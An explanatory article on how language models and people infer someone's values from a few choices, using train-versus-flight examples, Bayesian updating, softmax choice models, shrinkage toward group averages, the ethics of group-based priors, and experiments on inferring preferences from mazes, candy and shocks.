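# How language models infer a person's values from a few choices, and where they stereotype

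## The problem of reading values from choices

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to what users type. People use them for advice and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. Both uses require some idea of what the particular person cares about, and often the only evidence is a handful of past choices. Economists and psychologists worked on inferring people's aims from their choices long before chatbots existed. Research on whether language models can do this is newer, and a good part of it concerns the mistake of filling gaps in what is known about a person with assumptions about people of the same age, sex, nationality or other group.

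Suppose a user plans three trips with an assistant's help and each time chooses a train over a faster, cheaper flight. If the user then asks which bank to open an account with, or where to go on holiday in August, the assistant has only those three choices from which to infer what the user values.

Several explanations fit a user's choice of slow trains over cheap flights equally well. Most people would probably think first of concern about the climate, but the user may also be afraid of flying, or like having legroom and a table to work at. The choice may also be the employer's. Since January 2023 the University of Groningen has required staff to go by train on foreign business trips if the destination is less than 800 km away or the train takes less than nine hours. Utrecht University has a similar rule, and staff cannot avoid it on the grounds that the train costs more, according to *High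 costs no longer a valid argument*, an article on the university's news site, DUB. A lecturer there could take trains all year without having any view on the climate.

The explanations lead to quite different advice:

| Reason for the train | Holiday | Bank | What might get the user onto a plane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate concern | Somewhere within reach by train | One that does not lend to oil and gas companies, even at a slightly worse rate | A destination with no other way to get there |
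| Fear of flying | Anywhere that needs no flight, cruises included | No bearing | Very little |
| Comfort | Wherever the journey is pleasant | Little bearing; perhaps the bank with the least paperwork | A crowded train with two changes |
| Employer's rule | Quite possibly a cheap flight to Spain | No bearing | Any private trip |

If an assistant wrongly attributed the Utrecht lecturer's train trips to climate concern, it would recommend a bank with a worse rate and a holiday closer to home than the lecturer wanted. Seeing a fourth work trip by train would not correct the mistake, though seeing a private trip might. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method for listing possible reasons behind a choice. Its default prompt asks a language model to imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between two options and to write down distinct reasons for picking each.

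Guesses like these can now affect how a person's money is spent. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make travel arrangements, as reported in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In early December 2026 the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). Some can also shop, though the user still reviews the items and approves each purchase, as Steele explained in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time, and if they approve fewer purchases themselves, they will have fewer chances to catch a wrong guess.

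### Choices, preferences and values

A choice is something a person does, such as booking the train. A preference is the person's ranking of particular options, such as the train over the flight or a short journey over a cheap one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word for a subjective comparison and gives an example of how a choice can hide one. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing. She takes nothing out of politeness, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Anyone who saw only that she took nothing would conclude that she does not care for apples.

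Some economists have wanted to define preferences without referring to states of mind, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining them in terms of choices alone. In the simplest version, one option counts as at least as good as another for a person if the person ever chose it when the other was available. This definition records the three trips neatly, but the assistant can't use it to infer anything about the person's preferences among banks, because none of the options was a bank.

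The assistant needs something broader than a preference to get from trains to banks. A value is a wider and more lasting concern, such as fairness or security, that helps explain many preferences. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes ten basic values, says one defining feature of values is that they transcend specific actions and situations (Schwartz's *Understanding values* (2022) is a short summary). Background notes to the values questions in the European Social Survey (2023) give the examples of obedience and honesty, either of which may matter at work or school, in sport and politics, and with family or strangers.

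Of the four explanations for the train, only climate concern is clearly a value in this sense. Fear of flying is a strong aversion to one thing. A liking for comfort is somewhere in between, since it may well extend to choices of hotel but hardly to choices of savings account. The travel rule is the employer's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. They argue that without the reason, an AI system is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

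Values don't reliably predict choices either. According to Schwartz, almost any action bears on several values, and people trade them off. In *Climate awareness and air travel intention*, Zijlstra and Uitbeijerse (2023) surveyed Dutch travellers for KiM, the Dutch government's transport research institute. Of the respondents, 23% had an above-average awareness of flying's effect on the climate and still planned to fly within two years. Almost three quarters of that group cited a need to be free to discover the world. So even if the user had taken the three flights, the assistant could not have ruled out climate concern.

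People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values. In the same study, 38% of respondents mistakenly thought that a flight to Turkey causes more emissions than a cruise to Mexico. Someone who believes this could book the cruise because they care about the climate.

### What a language model has to work with

The nearest source is the conversation itself, which includes the three tickets and any remarks the user made. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) treats conversation as the place where a model has to uncover preferences the user has not stated. Many assistants also store notes from earlier conversations as memory. There may be a profile with the user's age, job or home town. Researchers often write such profiles for their studies. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), for instance, has models act as travel assistants and gives them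 a user's past choices, a short persona such as a student, or both.

These inferences rely on what the model learned about people in general during training. Its training text, written by millions of people, contains a great deal about who takes trains and why. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) proposes using that knowledge for the "cold start" problem, when an agent has not yet seen the user choose anything. A single request to a language model supplies a starting estimate for that user, and a separate statistical procedure revises it as choices come in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that choices alone may reveal too little about what someone means by "helpful" or "honest", and that a model trained on human text might approximate the meanings of such words. However, they think it would be a poor model of a human being on its own.

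Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The weights normally stay fixed while the assistant is in use, but the prompt changes. The prompt is the text the model processes before it replies, which the software assembles from the developer's instructions, any stored notes or profile, and the conversation so far. The same weights can produce a different holiday recommendation when the prompt contains three train tickets than when it contains three flights. Drawing conclusions from the prompt without changing the weights is called *in-context inference*. These conclusions are lost when the conversation ends unless the software has saved them.

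A *user model* is whatever a system represents about the person it is dealing with. Part of it may be in words, such as a line in a memory file that reads "prefers sustainable travel", which users can correct if they can open the file. Part may exist only in the model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. This activity may also affect what the system recommends, but nobody can correct it just by reading the reply.

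### The vocabulary of guessing

Researchers mostly use terms from Bayesian statistics to describe how a guess about a person's values should change with each observed choice. The *prior* is the set of probabilities assigned to the person's possible values before seeing any of their choices.

The source of the prior matters a good deal. Zijlstra and Jonkeren's *De Vliegende Hollander 2024*, another KiM survey, gives the main reasons Dutch people have for not flying in future: 26% name the environment or climate, 19% cost, 11% fear of flying and 10% their health. Business Travel News Europe's *Two thirds of travellers prefer rail over air* summarizes a BCD Travel survey of business travellers, in which 46% of respondents said rail was more convenient, 41% liked being able to work on the way, and 31% pointed to sustainability. Respondents to the BCD survey could give more than one reason, so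 the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. An assistant starting from the Dutch figures would put climate at the top of its list, even though it is the main reason for only about one person in four. An assistant starting from the business travellers would put it lower down.

The *likelihood* is how probable an observed choice would be if the person had a given value or, more loosely, if a given explanation were true. Someone with a severe fear of flying would take the train nearly every time. Someone worried about the climate sometimes flies, as KiM's 23% show. Each train ticket therefore counts a little more towards fear than towards climate concern, though most people wouldn't read it that way. If the train had been faster and cheaper than the flight, nearly everyone would have taken it, so the choice should hardly change the guess.

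Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood of the observed choices to give the *posterior*, the probabilities after taking those choices into account. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (Van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes how each posterior becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. *Inverse planning* means working backward from people's choices to their goals or preferences, using a model of how people choose. For single choices, researchers also use the term *inverse decision-making*.

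Three tickets provide little *individual evidence*, which means evidence from a person's own choices or statements rather than facts about their group. When there is little individual evidence, it makes sense to move the estimate toward the group average, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. This adjustment should shrink as the person makes more choices. *Stereotyping* is judging a person by a wrong picture of their group, or giving a correct picture more weight than the evidence warrants. It usually starts from a *demographic cue*, which is anything that suggests a person's group, such as a name, a dialect, a hobby or an explicit label.

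Suppose the user mentions being 27 and living in Amsterdam. In Zijlstra and Jonkeren's data, people in cities fly more than people in rural areas, and people aged 25 to 29 are more likely than any other age group to make three or more air trips a year. This doesn't fit the familiar image of the young city-dweller who avoids planes for the climate's sake. An assistant that knew these findings could still give them too much weight, since only about a fifth of that age group flies so often and this user has just taken the train three times.

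*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. If a well-calibrated assistant states 80% confidence in each of a hundred guesses, about eighty should be right. *Overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds accuracy. *Over-inference* is asserting something about a person that the evidence does not support. Calling a user an environmentalist on the basis of three train tickets would be over-inference even if the user were one.

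### Three questions

We can ask whether a model's guess about a person's values is accurate, whether it is based on the person or on their group, and whether the model's confidence in it is justified. People often confuse these questions and can easily mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to all three.

An assistant might ignore the tickets, guess climate concern from the user's age and city, and be right. It would have made the same guess about a neighbour of the same age who flies to Barcelona every month, so a correct guess about one user doesn't show that the assistant used the tickets. Testing what the guess depends on requires changing either the tickets or the age while keeping the other fixed.

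An assistant can also be well calibrated without learning anything about an individual. Assuming the KiM figures are right, it would be perfectly calibrated if it gave everyone in the Netherlands who has decided not to fly a 26% chance of having done so mainly for the climate. Conversely, an assistant could pick the right explanation for individual choices more often than most people would, but be poorly calibrated because it presents every pick as certain.

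No one kind of study answers all three questions. Experiments on how people infer each other's preferences provide a human baseline and test the Bayesian account on people, whom it was meant to describe. Simulated users provide the cleanest check on language models' accuracy. In van Steenkiste and Linzen's version, a simulated user picks one of three flights in each of five rounds, following preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and cost that the researchers gave it. Because the researchers know those preferences, they can work out the best possible guess after every round and compare the model's guess with it. Recorded choices by real people capture messier behavior, but they mostly show whether a model can predict what someone picks, and seldom why the person picked it.

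Tests that separate values from surface features get closer to the reason for a choice. Researchers design the options so that one fits a value the person may hold and the other only superficially resembles their earlier choices. For example, a user who takes trains might have to choose between a bank that refuses to fund oil companies and a bank with a locomotive in its logo. In surveys of values, people also report what they care about. Researchers can use those answers to check a guess about a value directly, and to see whether a model captures the differences between members of a group or only the group's average.

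The most direct way to test whether a model is responding to the person or to their group is an experiment that varies only a name, a dialect or a stated age. Audits of what assistants write and remember about users are well suited to finding over-inference, since they examine the assertions themselves. Researchers can score confidence in any study that has both a stated probability and a known answer to compare it with. Simulated users, recorded choices and surveys can all supply that answer, but an audit can do so only if someone asks the user.

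## What a few choices can show in theory

For values, Bayes' rule takes this form:

P(value | choices) ∝ P(choices | value) × P(value)

The posterior is on the left, and the likelihood and the prior are on the right. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each value the person might hold, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%.

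Suppose an observer wants to know only whether the user who keeps booking trains cares strongly about the climate. Suppose also that 30% of people do, that they take the train on 80% of trips like these, and that everyone else takes it on 40%. If 1,000 people each make one trip, 240 of the 300 who care strongly take the train, and so do 280 of the other 700. Those 240 are 46% of the 520 people on trains, so one train booking raises the probability that the user cares strongly from 30% to 46%. A second booking raises it to 63%, and a third to 77%.

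The calculation is quicker with odds. The prior odds that the user cares strongly are 3 to 7, and each train booking doubles them, because people who care strongly take the train on 80% of trips and others on 40%. A flight is stronger evidence than a train booking. People who care strongly fly on 20% of trips and others on 60%, so one flight divides the odds by three. If the user flew after three train trips, the observer's estimate of the probability that they care strongly would drop from 77% to 53%.

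The 40% matters as much as the 80%, but it is easier to forget. Psychologists call it pseudo-diagnostic inference when someone considers how likely a behavior is for people with a trait but not for people without it. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) illustrates the point with candy. If someone takes four candies, one of them an X, over a single candy of another kind, we learn almost nothing about how much they like X, since nearly anyone would take four over one. We learn much more if they pass up four other candies for a single X.

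### The softmax rule

The 80% and 40% have to come from somewhere, and researchers usually get such figures from a model of how people choose. The most common one is the *softmax* rule, which economists call the logit model:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

Utility is a number for how much the person wants an option, given its price, comfort, emissions and anything else they care about. The person tends to choose options with higher utility, and β sets how consistently they do so. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option they want most.

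With two options, the chance of choosing each depends only on the difference in utility. Those who care have an 80% chance of taking the train, or odds of 4 to 1, so for them β times the train's advantage is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. For everyone else the figure is about −0.41, which means they slightly favor the flight. If people had the same values but chose twice as reliably, those who care would take the train 94% of the time and the others 31%. One train booking would then raise the observer's probability that the person cares from 30% to 57%. If they chose half as reliably, those who care would take the train 67% of the time and the others 45%, and the same booking would raise that probability only to 39%.

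People's choices can look random even when they aren't careless. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior, and they derive the softmax rule for a person who never makes a mistake. The value of each option has a part that the observer can see and a part that only the chooser knows about, such as having a friend who lives along the railway line. The chooser always takes the option with the highest total value. If the hidden parts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the observer sees exactly the softmax probabilities. A low β can therefore mean that the observer can't see much of what matters to the chooser.

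Some inconsistency is useful. Taking the train on 80% of trips reveals something about how strongly a person prefers it to the flight, while always taking it shows only that they prefer it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for people still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer knows only that the viewer's choices get close to the best on average over time, the observer can learn which option is best, but no method can guarantee recovering how much better it is. If the viewer follows the softmax rule while their own estimates improve, an observer who knows β can recover the strengths of the preferences from how often the viewer chooses each option.

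### Starting from a group

An assistant may know which group a user belongs to, and values differ between groups. Suppose that 10% of one group and 60% of another care strongly about the climate. The table gives the probability that a user in each group cares strongly, given a run of train bookings, with the 30% prior for comparison.

| Prior | 1 train | 2 trains | 3 trains | 5 trains | 7 trains |
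| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 78% | 93% |
| 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 98% | Over 99% |

After the same three train tickets, the assistant should be 47% confident for a user from the first group and 92% confident for one from the second. It needs seven tickets from the first user to pass 90%, but only three from the second. If the shares are right and the assistant knows which group each user belongs to, neither estimate is a mistake. The prior matters less as evidence builds up. The two estimates are 45 percentage points apart after three tickets and about six points apart after seven.

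The table treats every trip as independent evidence, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the 40% describes people instead of trips, so that 40% of those who don't care strongly about the climate work for employers that require the train and take it every time, while the other 60% never do. The first ticket still raises the probability that a person cares strongly from 30% to 46%. But the second lowers it to 41% and the third to 35%, because people who care about the climate sometimes fly and people under a travel rule never do. An assistant that treated the tickets as independent would be at 77% after the third, and its estimate would keep rising with each further ticket.

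### Three errors

**Reading too much into one choice.** Suppose the assistant treats an ordinary choice as close to proof, assuming that people who care take the train 95% of the time and everyone else only 5%. One train booking then raises its estimate that the person cares from 30% to 89%, when the correct figure is 46%. One flight instead lowers the estimate to 2%, when the correct figure is about 13%.

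In terms of the softmax rule, this observer has set β too high. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that an observer becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, and that when a person makes a choice that serves their own preferences poorly, the likelihood the observer gives to those preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β increases. In their simulations of simple navigation tasks on a grid, assuming too low a β did much less damage than assuming too high a one, so they advise erring on the low side. They also estimated β directly by giving people a known goal and seeing how well their choices served it, which an assistant can rarely do with a user.

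**Counting the same choice twice.** The assistant sees one train ticket, decides that the user must belong to the group in which 60% care, and takes 60% as its prior. It then updates on the same ticket and reaches 75%. The right answer is still 46%, because the ticket was the only evidence that the user belonged to that group.

The full calculation confirms this. Suppose 40% of people belong to the 60% group and the rest to the 10% group, so that 30% of people overall are concerned about the climate. Seeing a train ticket raises the probability that the user is in the first group from 40% to only 49%, so the assistant was far too sure of the group. The probability of climate concern is now 75% if the user is in that group and 18% if not. Weighting these by 49% and 51% gives 46%, the same answer the assistant would have got by ignoring groups. An estimate of 75% would be justified only if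 the assistant had learned the user's group from something else, such as a remark by the user.

An assistant with a memory could count the same evidence twice without anyone noticing. It might write "eco-conscious traveler" in its notes after one booking, then treat the note and the booking as two pieces of evidence in the next conversation.

**Underrating the variety within a group.** This error is easiest to show with a quantity. Say the assistant wants to know how many euros extra a user will pay, on average, for the lower-emission version of an ordinary purchase. People in the user's group pay €4 extra on average. The assistant has seen three purchases, in which the user paid an average of €8 extra. Purchases vary a lot from one to the next, with a variance of 12, so an average of three has a noise variance of 12 ÷ 3 = 4. If personal averages and noise both follow normal distributions,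 the best estimate is:

estimate = group mean + w × (personal average − group mean)

w = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + noise variance of the average)

If the variance between people is 4, w is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5, and the estimate is €6. If the assistant wrongly believes that members of the group are much alike and takes the variance as 1, w falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the estimate is €4.80, even though the assistant has the right group mean and the right three purchases. With that variance, it would need twelve purchases averaging €8 to reach the €6 estimate that it should have reached after three.

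Lawrence Blum's *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004) lists this homogenizing of a group as one effect of stereotypes, along with a failure to notice when members have characteristics that contradict the stereotype. Researchers can look for homogenizing in language models by comparing the spread of a model's answers for a group with the spread of real members' answers.

### How much shrinkage is right

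The estimate moves from €8 to €6 because, in this example, people whose three purchases average €8 pay an average of €6 in the long run. Some of them do average €8 over time, but more usually pay less and happened to make three expensive purchases. Across the whole group, using each person's raw average gives a mean squared error of 4. Using the correct amount of shrinkage halves it to 2.

Too much shrinkage gives an error of about 2.7, which is worse than the correct amount but still better than the raw average, so it is hard to spot in overall accuracy scores. It makes estimates worse for unusual members of the group. For someone whose true figure is €8, the correct method will give €6 on average after three purchases, and the excessive one will give €4.80. Both are too low, but the second is €1.20 lower because it relies on a false belief about the group.

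An estimate close to the group average therefore doesn't prove stereotyping. After a single €8 purchase, the correct estimate is €5, even for an assistant that uses the true variance of 4. A tester who saw an assistant answer "about €5" could not tell whether it had seen one purchase and reasoned well or had seen three and estimated too low. The tester would need to know what evidence the assistant had, and adding more would help. After twelve purchases averaging €8, the correct estimate is €7.20, but the assistant that underestimates variety gives only €6.

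### Different values behind the same choices

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how values lead to choices and only has to infer the values. In practice both are uncertain, and different combinations of values and ways of choosing can produce the same behavior. Economists call this the identification problem.

The softmax rule has a mild version of this problem. It uses utility only multiplied by β, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. From choices alone, an observer can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically from someone who cares less but chooses carefully. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modeling travel, adds that inferring what people want from their choices requires assumptions about their options and information. An observer who leaves out something that affected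 the choices can mistake its effect for a preference, for example by concluding that someone loves trains when their employer requires them to travel by train.

People also make systematic mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe Alice, who sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there. She may have wanted the café and given in to temptation, preferred that particular donut shop all along, or not known that another branch nearer her starting point was open. The softmax rule allows a fourth explanation, that she chooses very erratically.

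Evans and his co-authors use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences together with their beliefs about which shops are open, their tendency to overvalue what is close at hand, and the level of noise in their choices. In one example, someone eats at the donut chain twice and at the café once. On the café trip, they take a longer route that avoids the donut shop, as someone might who knows they are easily tempted. The model gives a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A version without temptation infers from the same three meals that they prefer donuts, and treats the café trip as noise.

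An observer who treats systematic mistakes as noise can misjudge what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares an observer who knows a simulated person's bias with one who always assumes softmax choice. Using the wrong model harmed the inferences far more than differences between biases did. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far ahead for them to consider, and the softmax observer concludes that they value the two about equally. That observer's β was fixed at 10, however. When Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to people's actual behavior, they found that the softmax rule worked reasonably well despite many systematic biases, so an observer who doesn't know what kind of mistakes someone makes can at least assume more of them.

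More observation doesn't always help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which covers what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all their biases. Even an observer who could predict every action perfectly would not know how to separate the two, because any reward function fits any behavior if the planner is odd enough. At least three explanations predict the same future bookings for the train traveler: they care about the climate and choose sensibly, they want nothing and book trains by reflex, or they want to do as much damage to the climate as possible and always choose the opposite of what would achieve it.

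The last account is hardly more complicated than the sensible one by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, although most people would rule it out as absurdly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Turning the sensible traveler's program into the perverse one means reversing both the wants and the planner, which takes very little extra code. The account in which the traveler wants nothing is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal support, that a realistic account of human biases would need a longer program than these.

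They conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that behavior alone can't supply these. People must already share many of them, since they often agree on when someone else is being irrational. The theorem's implications for assistants are therefore limited, because it rules out learning values from behavior when simplicity is the only assumption, and every working system starts with more than that. Human writing is full of judgments about what other people wanted and where they went wrong, and a language model may well have absorbed many of these in training, along with the mistakes people share.

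A stated reason is also behavior, so an observer could explain it away by assuming a perverse enough planner. But if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say, a sentence from the user can distinguish between explanations that would fit any number of tickets equally well.

### The moral objection to accurate group priors

In the table, the user from the 10% group had to take seven train trips before the assistant's confidence about them reached 90%, while the user from the 60% group had to take only three. A calibrated assistant should treat them this way. The first user might still feel wronged, and some philosophers think that complaint would have merit.

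Some supposedly accurate priors are true statistics about something other than what is being guessed. Basu, in *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, discusses a customer who hands his car keys to a black man outside a restaurant because 90% of the valets there are black. The man may be a diner waiting for his own car. The 90% figure doesn't support the customer's guess very well, because he needs to know what share of the black men outside are valets. If nine of ten valets are black and thirty black men dine there that evening, only nine of those thirty-nine black men, or 23%, are valets. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* reports a related mistake in four experiments with about 9,000 participants. Given true figures on which groups the top performers came from, participants underestimated people from smaller groups because they didn't allow for how small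 those groups were.

Basu's other example can't be dismissed on those grounds. At a Washington social club, all of the staff and only a few of the members are black. A member sees a well-dressed black man and takes him for staff. Something similar happened to the historian John Hope Franklin when a woman at his own club ordered him to fetch her coat. The odds may favor the guess here, but Basu holds that it is still unfair. People want others to relate to them as they are, and not as their race or sex would lead someone to expect. The pattern that makes the guess likely to be right is also a product of discrimination.

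One response, which Basu attributes to the philosopher Tamar Gendler, is that we face a tragic dilemma and must give up some accuracy or some fairness. Basu prefers a view called *moral encroachment*, on which a belief needs more evidence to be justified when it carries more moral risk, much as courts require more proof in criminal cases than in civil ones. On this view, the club member didn't have enough evidence, even though the same odds would have justified a belief about the weather.

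Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, replies that the ordinary rules of evidence can explain much of what went wrong. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may believe that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. The woman at the club made the same leap from "probably staff" to "staff", and she would have gone beyond her evidence even if nothing moral had been at stake. Gardiner also compares beliefs based on group statistics with beliefs based on weak evidence about the individual, such as a careless remark by a third person. Beliefs of the second kind may be more likely to be false, yet they seem less objectionable. This suggests that the kind of evidence matters, as well as how much evidence is required.

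She also objects to moral encroachment because it can make a better-supported belief less justified than a worse-supported one if the first concerns something morally sensitive. Ignoring group statistics can also be unfair to individuals. A professor who was the first in her family to attend college may deserve extra credit because the odds were against her, and nobody can give her that credit without knowing the odds.

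Gardiner's distinction fits the Bayesian account well. An assistant keeps to "probably" if it holds a 60% probability that a user cares about the climate and lowers it to 5% after three flights, but not if it stores "cares about the climate" in the user's profile. But this reply is incomplete. As Gardiner acknowledges, some philosophers think that even believing "probably" can wrong a person when the belief rests only on their group. An assistant also has to act, and if it recommends the green bank to everyone in a group where 60% care about the climate, the other 40% get the wrong recommendation however carefully it words its beliefs.

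The dispute matters most when the assistant has little other evidence, and it can often get more. Suppose people who care strongly about the climate are twenty times as likely as others to give it as their reason for taking the train. If both users in the table gave that reason after their third trip, the assistant's estimate would rise from 47% to 95% for one and from 92% to over 99% for the other. The gap between them would shrink from 45 points to about five.

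## Experiments on how people infer each other's preferences

Psychologists have tested whether people infer preferences from choices roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Their experiments mostly use simple choices involving mazes, bags of candy and toys, so that they can calculate the Bayesian answer and compare it with what people say. On average, people often come close to that answer. They do less well with unpleasant options and with the choices of real strangers, and a group label complicates their judgments further.

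### A dot in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and the letters A, B and C marked the dot's possible destinations. The researchers told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien. The animation paused partway along the dot's path, and participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each letter.

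Some of the walls had a gap. The quickest way to B, in the lower right corner, was through the gap, so a dot that went around the top of the wall was probably not going to B. When the wall was solid, the same detour was about as good a route to A as to B, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely. They took into account a route that the dot had not used, just as someone watching the train traveler should ask whether there was a flight.

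The researchers' model infers the dot's destination from its path so far. It assumes that the dot tends to choose steps along the shortest route to its destination, and the β of the softmax rule sets how often it strays. The model then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each destination.

Because people don't agree on what a goal is, Baker and his co-authors tried three priors over goals: that the dot has one fixed destination, that its destination may change on the way, or that its goal may include a stop along the way. They also tried a rule of thumb that uses only the dot's latest move.

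In the first experiment, 16 people judged the destination as the dot moved. In the second, 16 people saw the whole path and judged where the dot had been heading at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four trips by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgment, where 1 is a perfect match.

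| Assumption about the goal | Judging during the trip | Judging afterward | Predicting a new route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed destination | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Destination can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most of the paths clearly headed toward one letter. Just past the wall, however, the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants who had seen the dot go around the wall and ignore the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb gave the two almost equal ratings. If the dot then turned toward B, participants switched to B at once, but the fixed-destination model still gave A the higher rating.

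In the third experiment, some aliens passed through the same square on every trip, even when it took them well out of their way. Participants expected these aliens to detour through that square from a new starting point too, and expected it more strongly when the detour was long or when they had seen it several times. Similarly, if a traveler always changed trains in the same small town despite having direct trains, we would expect them to change there again when starting from somewhere new.

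The assumption about goals that best matched participants' answers in the third experiment was different from the one that did so in the first two. This could look like choosing an assumption after seeing the results, so Baker and colleagues calculated how well each assumption explained the dots' movements, without using the participants' answers. In each experiment, the assumption that best explained the movements also best matched the participants' answers. People may therefore adjust their idea of what a goal is to fit the behavior they see.

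The high correlations still need careful interpretation. The researchers tuned β and the other settings to the human ratings, though they used cross-validation to keep the more flexible models from scoring better just because they were flexible. They also compared the models with averages across participants, which can look Bayesian even when few individuals do. Finally, we can know that an alien is heading for B without knowing anything about what it values.

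### Candy and electric shocks

Jern and colleagues introduce the problem of inferring preferences from a choice with the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch containing an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have put up with the eggplant to get the cookie.

Their first experiment reduced this problem to 47 choices among bags of candy (other researchers have since given the same choices to language models). The chosen bag always contained a candy called X. Participants sorted cards showing the choices by how strongly each choice suggested that the person who made it liked X. In the table, curly brackets mark a bag, and an average rank near 47 means participants considered the evidence very strong.

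| Choice | Model's probability that X is the person's favorite | Participants' average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {X, A, B, C} over {D} | 20% | 12.6 |
| {X} over {A} | 33% | 30.5 |
| {X} over {A}, {B}, {C} and {D} | 55% | 42.3 |
| {X} over {A, B, C, D} | 90% | 44.4 |

If nothing is known about five candies, the probability that one of them, X, is a person's favorite starts at 20%. Taking four candies over one leaves it at 20%, while taking X over four other candies offered separately raises it to 55%. Taking X over a bag containing all four of the others raises it to 90%, because people would make that choice only about once in 1,556 times under the model's assumptions.

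The model starts with the same bell-shaped prior for every candy, adds up the utilities of the candies in a bag and applies the softmax rule. The researchers fitted none of these assumptions to the participants' answers, yet the model's ranking of the 47 choices correlated at 0.98 with the average human ranking. Replacing softmax with each of two other common choice rules gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.96.

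Models that used only part of Bayes' rule did much worse. One ranked choices by how probable they would be if X were the favorite, and its correlation with participants was −0.51. It gave the highest score to cases in which only one bag was on offer, because the person was certain to take it, even though such a choice gives no information about their tastes. Another ranked choices by how surprising they were overall, and its correlation was 0.74. It scored a choice too highly when someone picked one of four bags that all contained X, which has a one-in-four probability but gives no information about whether the person prefers X.

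Older theories in social psychology proposed that observers look for telling features, such as whether the chosen option was the only one with a certain attribute, without using a model of choice. Jern and his co-authors tested this idea by listing ten features, including how many candies the person took and how many bags they passed up, and fitting a weight to each one using the human rankings. Even with all ten features, this model did worse than the Bayesian one in the candy experiment. When they trained it on some choices and tested it on others, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the Bayesian model on the same test choices.

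A second group of participants saw the same 47 choices with electric shocks in place of candy and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. The Bayesian model's correlation with the average ranking was still 0.90. But these participants agreed with one another much less than the first group did, and for 21 of 39 people, a single feature (not the same one for everyone) predicted their rankings better than the Bayesian model did.

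The logic of the candy table reverses when the options are shocks. Someone who takes shock X to avoid a set of four others reveals almost nothing about how they feel about X, since nearly everyone would do the same. Participants nonetheless put this choice in the middle of the order, with an average rank of 23.5. Someone who accepts four shocks, including X, when they could have had just one must find them all quite bearable. Under the model, this is the strongest evidence that the person tolerates X, but its average rank was only 28.5, and individual answers varied greatly. People may find it harder to reason about what others are willing to put up with, which is unfortunate because many real choices are of that kind.

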